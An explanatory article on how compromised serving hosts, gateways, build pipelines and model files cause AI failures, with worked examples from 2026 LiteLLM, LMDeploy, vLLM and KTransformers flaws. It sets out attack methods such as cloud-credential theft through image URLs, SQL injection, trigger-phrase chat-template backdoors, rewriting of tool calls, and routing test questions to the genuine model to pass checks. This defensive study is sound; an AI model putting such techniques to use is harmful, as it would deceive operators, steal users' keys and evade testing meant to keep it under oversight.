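# Compromised execution environments as a cause of AI failures: serving hosts, build pipelines, secrets and plugins

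## What is the execution environment of a model, and how can it fail when the model does not?

The execution environment of an AI model is everything other than the model's weights that helps produce its output and act on it: the machines, the software on them, the configuration, the keys and the tools. The weights are numbers set during training, and they do nothing on their own. A program has to load them, another has to put the user's words into the format the model learned, and more code has to carry out any actions specified in the model's output. Someone who breaks into this environment can make the system give false answers, leak its users' data or stop working without changing the weights.

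Few organisations own the whole environment. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, call the usual arrangement Model-as-a-Service. A provider runs the model behind an interface, developers build applications on that interface, and end users see only the application. Resellers often stand in between. One answer can therefore pass through the machines of three or four companies before it reaches the user.

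### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant, and a customer writes that her parcel never arrived and that she wants her money back.

Her message first reaches the application, which the shop's developers wrote and the shop controls. The application adds the shop's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, then sends everything to the model's server. To do this, it needs the server's address and a secret, meaning a password, key or token that grants access to whoever presents it. A false address would send every conversation to a stranger's server. If that server forwards the requests to the real one, the assistant keeps working and nobody notices.

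The address belongs to a gateway (also called a router or relay), a server that forwards requests from applications to model providers and usually holds the providers' keys. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes how LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, handles a request. The gateway checks that the application's key is valid and within its budget, then applies rate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. A routing component picks one of the deployments that share the requested model name, retries on another if the first fails, and moves to a different group of models if retries fail too. Last, the gateway translates the request into the provider's format.

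A few lines of configuration determine which model is used for each name. In a sample file from LiteLLM, one field holds the name that applications ask for, a second holds the model that receives the request, and a third points to the provider's key. Anyone who edits the second field can have a different model answer under the old name. The gateway's own master key is in the general settings of LiteLLM's *YAML configuration*. The shop may run the gateway itself or rent one, and whoever runs it can read the conversation, because a router that ends the encrypted connection holds the text unencrypted. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), this makes it possible to copy secrets and rewrite tool calls there.

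The serving host, the machine that loads the weights and answers requests, receives a list of messages. The first is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a helpful and concise financial assistant. The shop's prompt might allow refunds of up to 50 euros without human approval. The shop controls that text, but it is stored in a file or a database, and if someone changes 50 to 5,000 there, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will apply the new limit.

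The inference engine, the program that runs the model, now has to turn the list of messages into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process). It does so with a chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that these templates are small programs that run on every request, and that in GGUF, a common single-file format for open models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. A malicious template can add instructions that neither the shop nor the customer wrote. vLLM, a widely used engine, can return the finished prompt for inspection, but an intruder who controls the host also controls what it returns. The engine also has its own secret, an API key. The vLLM documentation page *OpenAI-Compatible Server* warns that this key protects only some of the server's addresses, and that at least one unprotected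 address lets callers use the model in the same way.

The provider, or the shop if it runs an open model itself, controls this host and chooses the weights file that the engine loads at start-up. If the file's path or version number is wrong, the engine may load a different model, or a copy of the right one with its numbers rounded to save memory, and the name in the reply can stay the same. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the model names in hosted interfaces as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations".

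The engine uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. Decoding picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Its settings control how much randomness to allow, how long the answer may be and which words to exclude. By default, vLLM takes some of these settings from a file in the model's online repository, if the file exists, so anyone who can edit that file can change the style and reliability of every answer without changing the weights. Too much randomness produces rambling answers. A list of forbidden words, which vLLM accepts as part of a request, could keep the word "refund" out of the assistant's replies.

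In this case the model's output is a tool call, a structured request to refund a certain order by a certain amount. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model does not run the operation itself. The developer's code or Anthropic's servers run it and return the result to the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, functions that the developer defines run in the developer's application, while tools such as web search run on Anthropic's servers. The shop's payment key can therefore stay in the shop's application, where the model never sees it. But the tool call reaches that application through the engine and the gateway, and anyone who alters the amount or the order number on the way causes a payment that the model did not request.

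The application sends the refund result back to the model along the same route, the model writes a one-sentence apology, and the customer reads it. The gateway then writes its logs. If someone had tampered with the log destination, the gateway would send a copy of every conversation to someone else without changing any answer.

### How the software got there

The shop wrote very little of this code. Its servers downloaded the gateway and the engine from a package registry, a public store of ready-made software. The main registry for Python is PyPI. The packages got into the registry through a CI/CD pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and publish software when its code changes. A machine called a runner carries out those steps. To publish a package, the runner needs a secret that the registry accepts.

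LiteLLM was attacked by this route twice in 2026. According to its executives Dholakia and Jaff (2026) in *Security Townhall Updates*, two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March before the registry quarantined them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* links the episode to credentials stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. On 21 October, according to the company's incident reports (LiteLLM, 2026), its release pipeline built, signed and published a version containing credential-stealing malware. An organization that installed the new version that morning would have had an intruder's code in its gateway, next to the keys, even though its model and prompt were unchanged.

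Model files reach users by a similar route. Developers of open models mostly release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the compact files that people run. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on the Hugging Face hub, with no independent check that a template in a converted file matches the original.

### Compromise and what it is not

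A compromise occurs when someone controls or alters part of the environment without authorisation. NIST's glossary entry for *compromise* gathers nine definitions from official documents, most of them about the disclosure of classified data or keys. One broader definition includes unauthorised modification of "a security-related system, device or process", which better fits a doctored template or a rerouted gateway. A provider who quietly substitutes a cheaper model cheats the customer, but this is not a compromise because the provider is authorised to alter the host.

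Poisoned data damages a model earlier, during training. NIST describes the attacker as inserting or modifying training samples. The resulting fault is in the model's weights, so every exact copy has it, however secure the host is.

Prompt injection is hostile text that the model reads, either directly from the user or from a web page or document that the application fetches. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the application is built to take in text. Zhou and colleagues explain that the system prompt, the user's words and the fetched document all become tokens in one sequence, and nothing in current models enforces their different levels of authority. Fogel and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from template tampering. Injected text starts out as data and has to pass for an instruction, while text from a tampered template is an instruction from the outset and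 doesn't go through filters on the user's input. Prompt injection can still lead to a compromised environment, since injected text may cause an assistant to reveal a key that gives access to it.

The remaining cases involve no attacker. A model with the right weights and prompt, running on a sound host, may still invent a refund rule that the shop never had, which is misbehaviour of the model. Other failures come from mistakes in the software. The LiteLLM release of July 2026 broke the reuse of cached prompts for some customers, which doubled or tripled their teams' daily spending while the answers stayed correct. A customer who saw only the bill might well have suspected fraud.

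We can distinguish the five by asking what would happen if the operator ran the same weights on a clean host with the same input.

| Cause | What is wrong | Who brought it about | On a clean host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Host, software, configuration, key or tool | An intruder | The fault disappears |
| Poisoned training data | The weights | Someone with influence over the training data | The fault remains |
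| Prompt injection | The text that the model reads | The author of that text | The fault remains while the text does |
| Misbehaviour | The model's learned behaviour | No attacker | The fault remains |
| Accident | Software or configuration | The operator or a supplier, by mistake | The fault disappears, unless the mistake comes along |

The comparison is less precise than it looks in the table. Models sample their answers, so one clean run proves little. "The same weights" must also mean only the weights, because an operator who copies a suspect GGUF file to a fresh machine copies its template too.

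### What the victim loses

Security engineers sort harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is lost when an intruder in the shop's gateway reads customers' names and addresses. Integrity is lost when the system, in NIST's terms, misperforms against its intended objectives and produces what the attacker wants. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) gives the example of coding agents. Their responses contain file edits and shell commands, so a router that modifies a response can change the code in a project as well as the text that a developer reads. Availability is lost when an intruder deletes the model files and leaves the shop with no assistant.

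A single break-in can do all of this. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, by the security firm Boost Security, reports that the intruder in the March attack used one hijacked GitHub account to make 70 private code repositories public, deface 15 others and wipe 182 more. Those losses were obvious, but a subtle loss of integrity on a serving host is much harder to spot because the answers keep coming and most of them are fine.

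### Service integrity

Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) give the most exact account of what a customer should be able to expect. They divide a deployment into five layers: model supply, inference runtime, interface and metering, context assembly (where the application combines the prompt, documents and tool results), and output. The shop's request crossed all five. Five trust boundaries separate parties with different interests. They lie between client and interface, between customers sharing a runtime, between texts of different rank inside the context, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its suppliers.

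The boundary between customer and provider gives rise to the goal that they call service integrity: the answers served are those that the promised model would give, at the promised price. Formally,

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \quad D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x)).$$

$x$ is one input, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the customer's workload, the set of inputs the promise covers. $M^*$ is the model in the contract, and $S$ is whatever actually serves the requests. Because models sample, $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are probability distributions over complete outputs, including any hidden reasoning, under the published decoding settings. $D$ is the parties' agreed measure of distance between distributions, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for harmless numerical differences between machines. In the second condition, $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service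 actually consumes on $x$, $\pi$ is the published price as a function of tokens, and $c(S,x)$ is the bill.

Suppose the promised model would approve the customer's refund 2% of the time, and the served system approves it 30% of the time. If $D$ is the total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the difference in probability, the gap is 0.28, far above any reasonable $\epsilon$. A customer who receives one approval still learns almost nothing, because the promised model approves some refunds too. Even if the promised model wrote every word, the second condition fails if the work took 1,000 tokens and the bill shows 1,400.

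The formula must hold for every $x$, so a host that answers a million requests faithfully and corrupts one violates it, even though that error would barely change an average over all requests. However, an intruder who only copies conversations satisfies both conditions. Zhou and colleagues add a requirement that loaded model files run no code beyond the declared computation. This rules out theft by code hidden in a model file, but not by an intruder who came in through the operating system.

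Few researchers have worked on service integrity. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 7 address it, while 53 address behavioural integrity, which covers jailbreaks and prompt injection. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together account for 16 studies, or 13.3%. Only 5 studies consider an attacker in the supply chain, and none of the 50 defences in the corpus targets one. The imbalance is probably real, since Zhou and colleagues ran extra searches for work on service integrity and took only a representative sample of work on behavioural integrity. But their scope excludes general cloud security, the source of much of what is known about server break-ins. Their six kinds of adversary also include no separate category for an outsider who has seized an honest provider's host and so has the same powers as a dishonest provider.

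### Why a test before release does not carry over

A developer who tests a model before release tests it on a particular host, with a particular template and particular decoding settings. Wu and colleagues argue that a test examines a served instance of a model, and they write the claim behind such an instance as five items: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the decoding and serving settings, and the behaviour of the interface. An intruder can falsify the last two while leaving the first three true. The developer's results would still hold for the weights, but they would not cover a host that the intruder compromised a month after the test.

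A hosted model's execution environment can change over time even without an intruder. A provider can switch machines, numerical precision or routing from one period to the next, often for honest reasons, so Wu and colleagues treat a hosted model as a random process. A good result in one period is evidence about that period, but not necessarily about later ones.

Repeating the release tests on the suspect host does not settle the matter either. In trials on eighteen open models, Fogel and colleagues found that their tampered templates, which acted only when a chosen phrase appeared, caused no measurable loss of quality on ordinary inputs. A host with such a template would therefore pass a test set that lacked the phrase. Wu and colleagues describe a provider who recognises test questions and sends them to the genuine model while sending other traffic elsewhere. An intruder who controlled the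 routing could do the same. The release tests are still useful as a record of how the genuine weights behave in a sound environment, which an operator needs to judge whether a suspect host's answers have drifted.

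## How are model-serving hosts and gateways taken over?

Most of the flaws that let intruders take over a serving host are familiar to web developers, because the host is a web server that accepts requests from strangers, downloads files and runs code from many other projects. An intruder therefore seldom needs to know much about language models.

A publicly known flaw usually has a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue, and an advisory, in which the software's maintainers describe the flaw and name the affected versions. The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, where someone elsewhere on the network can run programs on the host. They can then read the keys and conversations on the machine and change the answers it returns.

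### Fetching an address that a user supplies

Suppose a customer of the shop wants to show the assistant a photograph of a damaged parcel. Many inference engines accept a web address in place of the picture and download the picture themselves. The request then comes from the serving host, which can reach databases and control panels that the customer can't. If the engine doesn't check the address, an attacker can use the host to contact those systems. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

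LMDeploy, an inference engine from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a request forgery flaw (CVE-2026-33626) in every version before 0.12.3. Igor Stepansky of the security firm Orca Security discovered it. The project's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026) reproduces, attributes the flaw to an image loader that fetched any address without checking whether it was internal. By default, LMDeploy also accepted connections on all the machine's network interfaces and required no API key. The advisory and NVD's *CVE-2026-33626*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, both classify the flaw as request forgery, though some accounts call it a deserialisation flaw, which is a different weakness.

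The most valuable target an attacker can reach is often the cloud provider's metadata service. A rented machine can request temporary credentials to its owner's cloud account from this service, at a fixed internal address. Anyone who obtains them can do whatever the owner allowed the machine to do. The advisory describes this theft as the likely attack. Its published test shows LMDeploy contacting an address the tester chose, but doesn't show real credentials coming back.

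### The attack on LMDeploy

Sysdig, a cloud-security vendor, put a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy on the internet as a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory in its main database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026.

LMDeploy's maintainers had already posted the advisory on their own project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig doesn't measure the interval from that date because such pages are hard to search and defenders have to watch each project separately. Twelve and a half hours is therefore a fair measure of the warning most defenders had, but the attacker may have had much longer to prepare.

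The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes. In the first, the attacker gave LMDeploy an image URL that pointed to the metadata service's address for credentials. Two minutes later the attacker tried the local port of Redis, a data store that inference systems often use to cache prompts. Even an error message can reveal whether a program is listening on a port.

At 03:41 the attacker gave LMDeploy the address of a public service that records incoming connections. A connection there would have confirmed that the forgery worked and that the host could reach the internet. The attacker then requested the server's automatically generated list of functions and tried one that disconnects the engines in a cluster from each other. The affected versions required no login for this function by default. But the request was empty, without the engine identifier the function needs, so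 it was probably a test of access. The attacker ended the session by probing three more local ports, including the usual one for MySQL databases.

Sysdig found no exploit code in public repositories at the time. However, the advisory contained a sample request, and the attacker's first request used the same model name and target address, so the attacker had very little left to work out. Sysdig suggests that language models now help attackers turn advisories into exploits within hours. This is plausible, but nothing in this session shows whether one helped here. Sysdig also guesses that the attacker switched between two models in case one refused suspicious input. This is doubtful, because the engine fetches the picture before the model sees it, and the request Sysdig lists for the second model contained no picture.

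The attack on the decoy shows that obscurity gives software little protection. LMDeploy had 7,798 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, about a tenth as many as the best-known engines. We can't estimate how many real servers lost credentials from one attack on one decoy.

LMDeploy 0.12.3 rejects addresses that lead to internal networks. Operators can also protect the credentials by requiring the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which answers only callers with a session token. LMDeploy's image loader can't make the kind of request needed to get one. Sysdig considers this requirement the most cost-effective defence against the whole class of flaw. It also recommends a firewall rule that lets inference hosts connect only to model storage and logging services, which would block many of these requests even if the engine's check failed. Operators who can't update can remove image addresses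 from requests before they reach the engine.

### Parsing hostile media

A file can be dangerous even if its address passes the check. Many decoders, the programs that turn compressed video into pictures, are written in languages that don't stop a program from writing outside the memory reserved for it. An attacker can use a malformed file to trigger such an error and take control of the decoder.

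vLLM had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-22778, from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it. The project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), describes two errors that an attacker could combine. When vLLM received an invalid picture, it returned an error message containing a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory so that attackers don't know where to aim, and this one address cut the number of guesses from about 4 billion to about 8. The second error was in FFmpeg, a video library. vLLM passes videos to an image-processing library called OpenCV, which includes its own copy of FFmpeg, and the decoder there could write past the end of its memory. Together the errors let the sender of a video run commands on the host.

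vLLM asks for no API key by default. Setting one didn't help, because the attack also worked through an address that the key doesn't protect. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw Critical, since an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. But the flaw affects only servers that run a model for video, so an operator whose model reads text alone was safe from it.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) listed no known exploitation on 3 February 2026, but that was only a day after the advisory appeared, too early to say much about later attacks.

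### Running code or templates that come with a model

Some model repositories contain Python code needed to load the model, as well as its weights. Engines normally run this code only if the operator has turned on a setting to trust it. In vLLM, CVE-2026-22807 allowed the code to run at start-up even when that setting was off. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw.

Chat templates carry a similar risk. Fogel and colleagues tested tampered templates that changed the model's instructions. In SGLang, another inference engine, a malicious template could run commands on the host itself (CVE-2026-5760) because one function processed templates without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do. The remedy is to process every template in a sandbox.

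A firewall against incoming connections doesn't stop either attack, because the operator downloads the hostile file. The attacker has to get a doctored model into a repository that people use. Operators can reduce the risk by pinning each model they load to an exact version and reviewing any code or template that comes with it.

### Internal ports that load serialised objects

Large models often run as several programs that pass work to each other. To send an object from one Python program to another, the sender turns it into a string of bytes (serialisation) and the receiver rebuilds it (deserialisation). Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can include instructions to call functions. Whoever writes the bytes can therefore run code on the machine that loads them, so a program should accept pickled data only from trustworthy senders.

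According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26210 Detail*, one operating mode of KTransformers, an open-source inference engine, opened a port for the scheduler, the component that distributes work. In versions up to 0.5.3, this port listened on all network interfaces, required no login and unpickled every message it received.

VulnCheck's *KTransformers Unsafe Deserialization RCE via balance_serve* credits Valentin Lobstein, who publishes as Chocapikk, with discovering the vulnerability. In *Fix unsafe pickle deserialization in gRPC PolicyServer (CVE-2026-26210)*, Chocapikk (2026) proposed that the port accept connections only from the same machine by default. He also proposed adding a code to each message, computed from its contents and a shared secret, so that the scheduler could reject messages from outsiders. Replacing pickle with a data-only format would protect more, because even someone with the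 secret couldn't use a message to run code.

In July 2026 a second advisory, VulnCheck's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ*, described an unprotected scheduler port of the same kind in versions up to 0.6.3 and listed a code change that fixes it. An operator who had only updated past the versions in the first advisory could still have been exposed.

Other engines have had the same weakness, partly because their developers copied each other's code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports unsafe combinations of pickle and ZeroMQ, a messaging library, in software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft as well as in vLLM and SGLang. Some files were identical line for line. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the pattern to a flaw in Meta's Llama framework, CVE-2024-50050. Each project had to find and fix its own copy of the flaw.

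### Management interfaces open to the internet

Intruders can sometimes take over a host without exploiting a software flaw. Ray, a system for spreading computation over a cluster of machines, has a management interface that accepts programs to run, called jobs. Ray's developers designed it for a trusted network. If an operator leaves the interface open to the internet without a login, anyone can submit a job and use the cluster's processors. Attackers have used exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency.

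Ollama, a program for running open models on a user's own computer, by default accepts connections only from that computer. Its interface has no built-in login. Someone who opens it to the network so a colleague can use it may also open it to everyone else, and anyone who connects can then run the models on the owner's computer or delete them.

In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama hosts that were reachable from the internet. They counted every distinct host they found over 293 days of scanning, so the total is larger than the number online on any one day. It may also include honeypots. A reachable host isn't necessarily compromised, so the figure roughly measures how many hosts attackers could try to take over.

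The remedy for both programs is to keep the management interface on a private network and put a login in front of it.

### Gateways: the LiteLLM flaws of 2026

A gateway is a more valuable target than a single engine because of the keys it holds. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an intruder on a LiteLLM host finds the master key, the database password, the providers' keys and any conversations the gateway has logged. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same host.

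CVE-2026-42208, the flaw that the most people could exploit, was in LiteLLM's login check, which looks up each caller's key in a database. According to the maintainers' alert, quoted in The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), LiteLLM inserted the caller's key into the text of the database query. A caller could therefore send database commands in place of a key, an attack known as SQL injection. Attackers didn't need a valid key, because the flaw was in the step that checks for one.

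Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that Sysdig observed the first attempt 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory entered GitHub's main database, and more than five days after LiteLLM had posted it on its own project page. The attacker immediately targeted the three tables that hold users' keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. When the first form of a table name failed, the attacker switched to LiteLLM's exact capitalisation, which suggests that they had studied the software. But Clark saw no use of stolen keys and describes the episode as an attempt, "not a confirmed compromise", so the word "exploited" in the news headline overstates the evidence.

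CVE-2026-42271 affected two LiteLLM functions for testing tool servers, which are programs that give a model access to other software. To test a server before saving it, users submitted the command that starts it, and LiteLLM ran that command on the gateway's host. According to GCVE (2026), LiteLLM checked that the caller had a valid key but not that they were an administrator, so any employee with an ordinary key could run any command.

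CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June 2026, at least six weeks after a fix became available. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that no details of the attacks are public, so the victims and their losses are unknown. Attackers were still trying to exploit the flaw on 7 November, when the Shadowserver Foundation's honeypots received 167 connections aimed at it, according to GCVE's record. Honeypots are decoys, so this count doesn't show how many real gateways remained vulnerable.

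A flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM runs on, made it possible to bypass the need for a valid key. The flaw was in how Starlette handled the part of a request that names the website. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* describes a test in which researchers combined this flaw with the one in LiteLLM and ran commands on a gateway without any key. Help Net Security found no confirmation that real attackers had done the same.

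Obsidian Security itself discovered a chain of three flaws in LiteLLM that let an ordinary user run commands on the host. Users could create their own keys and list the functions each key could call. LiteLLM gave the key access to every function listed, even those meant for administrators. One of those functions let users edit their own records, including the field that made someone an administrator. Administrators could upload Python code for checking requests, and the sandbox failed to contain it.

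Obsidian Security demonstrated the whole chain on a test system, then took over a developer's coding assistant connected through the gateway. It reported the flaws on 19 February. LiteLLM released its first patch within five days but didn't finish fixing the flaws until 25 April.

| Flaw | Who could use it | Fixed in LiteLLM version | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Anyone who could reach the gateway | 1.83.7 | Clark saw attempts, but no confirmed theft |
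| CVE-2026-42271 | Anyone with a valid key | 1.83.7 | CISA lists it as exploited |
| CVE-2026-42271 with the Starlette flaw | Anyone who could reach the gateway | 1.83.7, with Starlette 1.0.1 | Horizon3.ai demonstrated it |
| CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217 | Anyone with an ordinary user account | 1.83.14-stable | Obsidian Security demonstrated it |

An operator who updated to LiteLLM 1.83.7 in response to CISA's warning would still have been vulnerable to part of Obsidian Security's attack chain. Even later versions deliberately let administrators start tool servers, which allows them to run commands on the host. Obsidian Security therefore advises operators to treat access to a LiteLLM administrator's account as equivalent to control of the host.

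### Why were these systems so exposed?

Developers mostly expected these engines to run on private networks, where every machine that can connect belongs to the same owner. Leaving out logins there saves work and makes it easier to connect the parts of a cluster, but the same defaults are dangerous on a rented machine with a public address. LMDeploy required no key and listened on every network interface. The KTransformers scheduler did the same, on a port customers had no reason to use.

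Model-serving machines are also worth more to an intruder than an ordinary web server. They have expensive accelerators, the processors that run models, and they need access to the storage that holds the weights. Sysdig says operators typically give them broad permissions in the cloud account, sometimes including access to training data and other accounts. It cites no survey of how common this is, but such permissions would explain why the attacker on LMDeploy asked for credentials first.

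Serving software also relies on a lot of third-party code. Other people wrote the video decoder that made vLLM vulnerable and the Starlette framework that LiteLLM uses. An engine that adds support for pictures and video inherits the flaws in the libraries that read them, often through a bundled copy that the operator doesn't know is there. Sysdig and Clark add that teams often install AI software without the usual security review. This is the impression of a company that sells security products, but the exposed Ollama hosts are consistent with it.

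### Hardening a serving host

The most effective single step is to make engines and gateways unreachable from the internet. That would have stopped a stranger from directly exploiting CVE-2026-42208 or the KTransformers port. It helps less when a public application passes users' material to a private host. The shop's customer never connects to the inference engine, but the application still sends it the URL of her photograph, and could send it the URL of a malicious video in the same way.

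For this reason, the host also needs limits on what it can do after a break-in. It should run the engine under an account with few permissions, hold cloud credentials that open only the storage it needs, and connect only to a short list of machines. These limits reduce what an intruder gains from a flaw in a decoder or a template, though they don't remove the flaw.

Operators need to update quickly, because a monthly schedule would have left LMDeploy exposed for weeks after the first attack on Sysdig's decoy. Operators who cannot update immediately can often block just the function that contains the flaw, as Horizon3.ai recommends for LiteLLM's tool-server tests.

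Updating also doesn't undo what an intruder has already done. Clark advises anyone who ran a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway on the internet to assume its database is compromised and replace every key in it, even without proof of theft. Obsidian Security recommends checking the gateway's installed code and configuration, because an intruder can add a program there that runs on every request but doesn't appear in the administrators' control panel.

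## What can an intruder on the serving path change in a model's answers?

An intruder who controls a serving host or a gateway can alter an answer at several points. The table lists them from the model's weights outwards.

| What the intruder changes | Access needed | What the user sees | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | A program on the same graphics card, or control of the host | A sudden collapse in quality | The change disappears when the engine reloads the file |
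| Weights on disk | Permission to write model files | Anything from nonsense to a slight bias | The change remains |
| Chat template | Permission to write model files or engine settings | Normal answers until a trigger appears | The change remains |
| System prompt | Permission to write to the file or database that holds it, or control of a gateway | Odd topics, or rules the operator never set | A stored change remains |
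| Decoding settings | Engine settings, or control of a gateway | Rambling, short or careless answers | A saved default remains |
| Returned text | Control of the engine or a gateway | A fluent answer with altered content | The rewriting resumes if its code is installed |
| Tool calls | Control of the engine or a gateway | Often nothing | The rewriting resumes if its code is installed |

Restarting the software doesn't undo an action that an altered tool call has already caused. For example, if an altered call made a shop issue a false refund, restarting the gateway doesn't return the money.

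### The weights

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. A program that accesses the same rows of memory very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card in an attack they called GPUHammer. Their program shared the card with the victim's model but had no permission to write to the model's memory. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of an image classifier from about 80% to 0.1%.

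Changing one bit can have this large an effect because of how computers store fractions. The 16-bit format common for weights has five bits for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes roughly 655 and dominates the results of every later step that depends on it.

GPUHammer demonstrated its attack in a laboratory, on image classifiers rather than language models. The attacker has to run code on the victim's GPU, which is possible when a cloud provider shares the GPU among customers but not when the operator has sole use of it. Error-correcting memory repairs single bit flips, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. An intruder who wants a subtle and lasting change would do better to replace the weights file, though the new file would not match the publisher's copy.

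### Instructions and settings

An intruder can change answers less noticeably through a chat template, which can add instructions to selected requests. In the laboratory trials by Fogel and colleagues, the models' average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when a user's message contained the trigger phrase. Other templates were designed to make the models include a web address chosen by the attacker, and these worked more than 80% of the time.

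The system prompt affects every conversation, so people soon notice a crude change to it. In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new instructions directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever added them had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

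This incident really happened, but the explanation for it comes from xAI itself. The company didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. The second of these promises suggests that someone inside the company made the change. It still counts as a compromise in the sense used here, because that person had no authority to change the prompt.

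In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall reported that its automated testing agent had used SQL injection to get into the database of Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant. The database held Lilli's system prompts and its users' conversations, and the flaw allowed writing as well as reading. An intruder could have changed the advice that consultants received by editing the prompts, without releasing any new software. CodeWall didn't report altering a prompt. McKinsey said that it had fixed the flaw and had found no evidence of unauthorised access to confidential client information.

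A change of instructions can also look like a change of model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that resell access to models. In a pilot test, correct answers from Claude Opus rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing. The pilot didn't isolate the cause, but it shows why a customer can't infer from poor answers that someone has swapped the weights.

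Tampering with decoding settings is just as hard to diagnose. Many models generate extra reasoning tokens before they answer, and a request can set the level of reasoning effort. A gateway that lowers this setting saves money, and the answers still come from the right model but are weaker. Changing the setting in a single request affects only that request, but a new default in the engine's configuration remains after a restart. None of the attacks reviewed here relied on decoding settings alone.

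### Why a gateway can read and rewrite everything

TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, secures a connection between two machines. An application that uses a gateway has one encrypted connection to the gateway, which opens another to the model provider. The gateway decrypts each request to choose a provider and attach the right API key, then encrypts it again for the next connection. It also decrypts and re-encrypts the answer on the way back, so both the request and the answer are briefly unencrypted in the gateway's memory.

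To do this on a public wireless network, an attacker would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate. A gateway doesn't have to do either, because the customer has set up the application to send requests to it. The certificate proves that the application has reached the gateway, but not that the answer is the one the provider sent.

If an intruder in the gateway raises the shop's refund from 40 to 400 euros, the function's name and the format are still correct, so the application can't detect the change by checking them. With a coding agent, the intruder can alter an install command instead. Changing one letter of the package name may be enough if the intruder has already published a malicious package under the misspelt name. A filter that checks only the download's source website would not block it, because both packages are in the same registry.

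Requests often pass through several gateways. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives an example with four: a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, a wholesaler that pools keys, the routing service OpenRouter and the host that runs the model. The customer chooses the first and can't see the others. Any of the four can read and rewrite everything that passes through it, and an honest gateway closer to the customer can't detect that one further along has altered the answer.

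*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that this problem is structural and that detection alone can't solve it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* takes a similar view and proposes handling the text inside protected hardware that the gateway's operator can't read.

### Abuse of a gateway's administrative functions

An intruder with an administrator's account can reassign model names and install request-checking code through the gateway itself, without writing a program to intercept traffic. The gateway keeps these settings in its configuration file or database, so they survive a restart.

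Obsidian Security's work on LiteLLM showed that an attacker can take over a model's response directly instead of tricking the model with hostile text. Obsidian used a test gateway to take over a developer's coding assistant. Nobody has reported criminals doing this by the same route.

Attackers have tried to abuse the gateway's connection test, which lets an administrator check that the gateway can reach a new provider. To run the test, the gateway sends a request, along with a key, to an address that the caller supplies. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes requests that named the attackers' server as the provider and the gateway's master key as the key to send. Each source address appeared on a single day and typically sent exactly 159 requests, which suggests an automated scan. The number of attempts that succeeded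 is unknown.

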